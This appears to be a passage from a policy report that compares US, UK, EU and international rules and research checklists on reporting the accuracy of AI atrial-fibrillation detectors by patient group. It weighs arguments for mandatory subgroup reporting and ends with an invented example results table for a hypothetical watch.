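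The rule does not specify sample sizes or accuracy measures, and it places no direct duty on developers that do not receive federal funding. A hospital may therefore have to judge a product's risk without being able to require results by group, unless its purchasing contract provides for them.

The duty to identify tools also works poorly for neural networks. An ECG model may take only the voltage trace as input, but Karabayir and colleagues showed that software can identify sex from that trace. A hospital that searched only for tools with a "sex" field would miss such a model, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use.

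### The United Kingdom and international principles

Margaret Whitehead led an independent UK review of equity in medical devices, which reported in March 2024. It examined optical devices, AI and genetic risk scores. It recommended that new pulse oximeters should need enough clinical data to show that they are accurate both overall and in people with darker skin. The review could not impose requirements on manufacturers.

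The government said in its response that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was asking applicants to describe how they would address bias in new devices. An applicant could answer by describing a varied training dataset, without reporting how many cases of atrial fibrillation the finished product missed in each group.

In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada wrote an early set of principles for machine learning in medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a revised set of ten in January 2025. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, with samples of adequate size. They should also tell users how well the model performs in appropriate subgroups. The principles are not binding and do not define "adequate" or "appropriate".

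### The European Union

EU law is binding but less specific about groups. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires the plan for a clinical investigation to address how well participants represent the target population and to justify the statistical design, including a sample-size calculation where applicable. The plan does not have to include accuracy by sex, ethnicity, BMI or blood pressure.

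The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on, and to look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. The instructions must, where appropriate, give performance for specific groups, but the Act does not list the groups or require confidence intervals.

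A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses that the Act lists, such as software for screening job applicants. For AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AF detectors that need an independent assessment under the device regulation, as most diagnostic software does.

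The duties may also change before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Any equivalent requirement would then have to come from future rules under device law.

### Cardiology societies and research checklists

Statements from cardiology and heart-rhythm societies mainly advise doctors on using these devices. For example, the European guideline by Van Gelder and colleagues requires an ECG to confirm AF. A 2024 American Heart Association statement on AI in heart disease discusses biased data and the need to validate models in diverse populations. In 2025 the European Heart Rhythm Association and partner societies published a 29-item checklist for AI studies in their field. These documents can influence researchers and journals, but they do not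 determine which products reach the market.

Three sets of recommendations from research groups come closer to specifying a table of results:

- **STANDING Together** (2024) has 29 recommendations on documenting and using health datasets. Developers should identify which groups might be at risk of harm in a particular use, then check performance in those groups. The choice depends on the use, so an AF detector's developers could reasonably include skin tone, BMI and blood pressure.
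- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) is a checklist for studies of prediction models. Researchers should explain how they chose the study's size and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones.
- **STARD-AI** (2025) is a 40-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which makes it the best fit for a trial that compares an AF detector with an ECG. It covers sample size, the precision of results, and bias and fairness.

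Journals can require a completed checklist for publication, but this doesn't affect a manufacturer that never submits its test to a journal. A completed checklist also doesn't guarantee that a study is large enough. Researchers could follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still report an interval of 28–99% for a small group. The interval would be more useful than a percentage alone because it would show readers how little the study had measured.

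### Where the documents agree and differ

| Document | Status | Binding | Groups named | Sample size or intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft | No | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment | Intervals for all results; subgroup power only for claims |
| FDA guidance on sex | Final, reissued 2025 | No | Sex | Advice on enrolment and analysis |
| FDA guidance on age, race and ethnicity | Final, 2017 | No | Age, race, ethnicity | Enough people where differences are likely |
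| FDA draft on pulse oximeters | Draft | No | Skin tone | At least 150 participants |
| US section 1557 rule | Duty began May 2025 | Yes, for funded care providers and insurers | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | Neither |
| UK equity review | Published 2024 | No | Mainly ethnicity and skin tone | Enough data on darker skin for oximeters |
| International regulators' principles | Final, 2025 | No | Age, sex, race, ethnicity and others | "Adequate" samples |
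| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Yes | None for accuracy | Sample-size justification |
| EU AI Act | Device duties due August 2028 | Yes | Groups relevant to the use | Neither |
| STANDING Together | Published 2024 | No | Depends on the use | No fixed number |
| TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI | Published 2024 and 2025 | Only if a journal requires them | Key subgroups | Both |

The documents broadly agree that test data should represent the people who will use a device, although a representative sample may include too few people from small groups. They differ most on how precisely developers should measure the device's accuracy in each group. The laws in the table set general duties, while the detailed statistical advice comes from non-binding documents.

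BMI and blood pressure probably receive little attention because anti-discrimination law and earlier policy on clinical trials focus on race, sex and age. Yet BMI and blood pressure can affect heart signals and are cheap to measure.

### Arguments for and against strict requirements

One argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary guidance has had limited effect. Only 25% of oximeter summaries mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour. Manufacturers also have little commercial reason to publish a weak result for one group if their competitors publish none. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of publishing, let researchers combine results from several products, and help hospitals meet their own legal duties.

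Regulators could impose at least three kinds of requirement: that developers publish whatever results they have for each group, test a minimum number of cases in each group, or reach a minimum accuracy in each group. The main objections are weakest against compulsory publication and strongest against a minimum accuracy.

FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) warns that developers should expect to spend more time on documentation under the FDA's draft guidance on AI. The draft also recommends testing at different sites from those that supplied the training data. Recruiting participants would cost far more than the paperwork. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% from one of 90% takes about 430 people with atrial fibrillation per group, which a small company might not be able to afford.

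A developer that has run the subgroup analysis already has the counts, so publishing them takes little extra work. Recruiting people with known AF avoids screening thousands of others to find cases. Regulators could also set minimum participant numbers only for traits where physiology or earlier studies predict a problem, such as skin tone for a green-light watch. This would still burden a small company, so the requirement should depend on the harm that a missed case could cause.

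In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments concern generative AI, but the same argument applies to requirements for subgroup testing. A detector that finds 80% of atrial fibrillation cases in one group and 95% in another may still help people in both groups who would otherwise not be screened.

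That is a good reason not to withhold every device with an accuracy gap, but a weaker reason not to disclose the gap. Regulators could authorise such a device with its results on the label and set a deadline for further testing. For pulse oximeters, the FDA generally intends to review a submission within 30 days if the manufacturer has data showing comparable performance across skin tones and changes only the label.

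Detailed rules can have other drawbacks. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that a JAMA commentary called the oximeter draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless it was refined. Regulators can reduce this risk by consulting on a draft first, as the FDA has done, although the oximeter draft has been open for almost two years.

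Testing accuracy by group requires data on ethnicity and health, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Publishing results for small groups also risks identifying patients. If a table shows that one Pacific Islander with atrial fibrillation took part at a named hospital, people who know that patient might recognise them.

Trial participants can consent to having these data collected, and the AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. Developers need to publish only totals. Where a count is very small, they could combine figures from several hospitals or give the full figures only to the regulator. Omitting the group altogether would protect privacy, but readers would not see that almost nobody in it took part.

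A mandatory table of subgroup results could include alarming but unreliable figures that come from one or two patients, such as the AUROC of 0.39 for ventricular tachycardia in Black patients in the Boston benchmark. Doctors might then avoid using a device on patients for whom it works well. Developers could also recruit a few easy cases from each group to fill the table.

Leaving out small groups does not improve the evidence. Readers need to see the confidence interval and the number of people with AF beside each percentage, so they can tell which figures are too uncertain to use. Regulators could also require developers to label a result "too few to judge" when it is based on fewer than a set number of cases. For sensitivity, only people in AF should count toward that number.

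Compulsory publication is therefore the easiest of the three forms to justify. Minimum case numbers are justified where there is a specific reason to expect an accuracy gap. A minimum accuracy for every group is harder to defend as a general rule, because differences in illness can lower accuracy even in the best possible model. Such a rule could also deny a useful device to the group it was meant to protect.

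A senator has released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Regulators could apply reporting rules to software updates. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a developer can plan in advance. Requiring each plan to include accuracy by patient group would close the gap in Anumana's published criteria, which do not mention groups.

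### A reporting table for a hypothetical AF detector

The following invented example shows what a developer could publish for a watch that checks the pulse signal for atrial fibrillation (AF). The developer tests the watch on 1,200 people at several hospitals, taking one recording from each. A simultaneous ECG shows AF in 600 of them. The developer uses the same decision threshold for everyone, chosen before the test using data from other patients.

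Participants report their own ethnicity. Staff measure height, weight and blood pressure, and classify skin on the Monk scale. Each group has as many people without atrial fibrillation (AF) as with it. For simplicity, the software rejects recordings only from people in AF.

Sensitivity appears twice, first among people who got a result and then with every rejected recording counted as a miss. The brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

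| Group | People with AF | No result | Detected | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with no result as a miss | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 30 | 530 | 93.0% (91–95) | 88.3% | 98.0% (97–99) |
| Women | 300 | 15 | 266 | 93.3% (90–96) | 88.7% | 98.0% (96–99) |
| Men | 300 | 15 | 264 | 92.6% (89–95) | 88.0% | 98.0% (96–99) |
| BMI below 25 | 200 | 6 | 181 | 93.3% (89–96) | 90.5% | 98.5% (96–99) |
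| BMI 25–29.9 | 200 | 8 | 180 | 93.8% (89–96) | 90.0% | 98.5% (96–99) |
| BMI 30 or above | 200 | 16 | 169 | 91.8% (87–95) | 84.5% | 97.0% (94–99) |
| White | 200 | 6 | 184 | 94.8% (91–97) | 92.0% | 98.0% (95–99) |
| Black | 150 | 14 | 120 | 88.2% (82–93) | 80.0% | 98.0% (94–99) |
| Asian | 100 | 4 | 91 | 94.8% (88–98) | 91.0% | 98.0% (93–99) |
| Hispanic | 100 | 4 | 90 | 93.8% (87–97) | 90.0% | 98.0% (93–99) |
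| Other ethnicity | 50 | 2 | 45 | 93.8% (83–98) | 90.0% | 98.0% (90–99) |
| Monk shades 1–4 (lightest) | 250 | 6 | 233 | 95.5% (92–97) | 93.2% | 98.0% (95–99) |
| Monk shades 5–7 | 200 | 7 | 183 | 94.8% (91–97) | 91.5% | 98.5% (96–99) |
| Monk shades 8–10 (darkest) | 150 | 17 | 114 | 85.7% (79–91) | 76.0% | 97.3% (93–99) |
| Hypotension | 40 | 6 | 30 | 88.2% (73–95) | 75.0% | 95.0% (83–99) |
| Normal or elevated blood pressure | 260 | 11 | 232 | 93.2% (89–96) | 89.2% | 98.5% (96–99) |
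| Stage 1 hypertension | 150 | 6 | 135 | 93.8% (89–97) | 90.0% | 98.0% (94–99) |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 150 | 7 | 133 | 93.0% (88–96) | 88.7% | 98.0% (94–99) |
| Monk shades 8–10 and BMI 30 or above | 50 | 10 | 30 | 75.0% (60–86) | 60.0% | 96.0% (87–99) |

The sensitivity gap between people with the lightest and darkest skin is 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 16). It grows to 17.2 points when rejected recordings count as misses, so a table that omitted rejections would leave out much of the gap. The gap between White and Black participants is smaller, at 6.6 points, because ethnicity only partly reflects skin tone.

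In the last row, the watch detected 139 of 144 cases (96.5%) among people with a BMI of 30 or above, lighter skin and a usable recording. The lower sensitivity in the obese group as a whole comes from the people who also have dark skin. The developer should plan this comparison by both BMI and skin tone in advance.

The 90% confidence interval for the gap in sensitivity between men and women runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points. If the developer had set an acceptable limit of 5 points before the test, it could reasonably describe the detector as similarly sensitive in both sexes. It could not make the same claim about people with low blood pressure, because only 34 people with both low blood pressure and AF got a result.

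The developer should also convert the figures into numbers of people, as the FDA's fictional ECG summary does. The table below assumes that 2% of users have AF and counts people with AF who get no result as missed.

| Per 10,000 users | Lightest skin (shades 1–4) | Darkest skin (shades 8–10) |
|---|---|---|
| AF detected | 186 | 152 |
| AF missed | 14 | 48 |
| False alarms | 196 | 261 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 37% |
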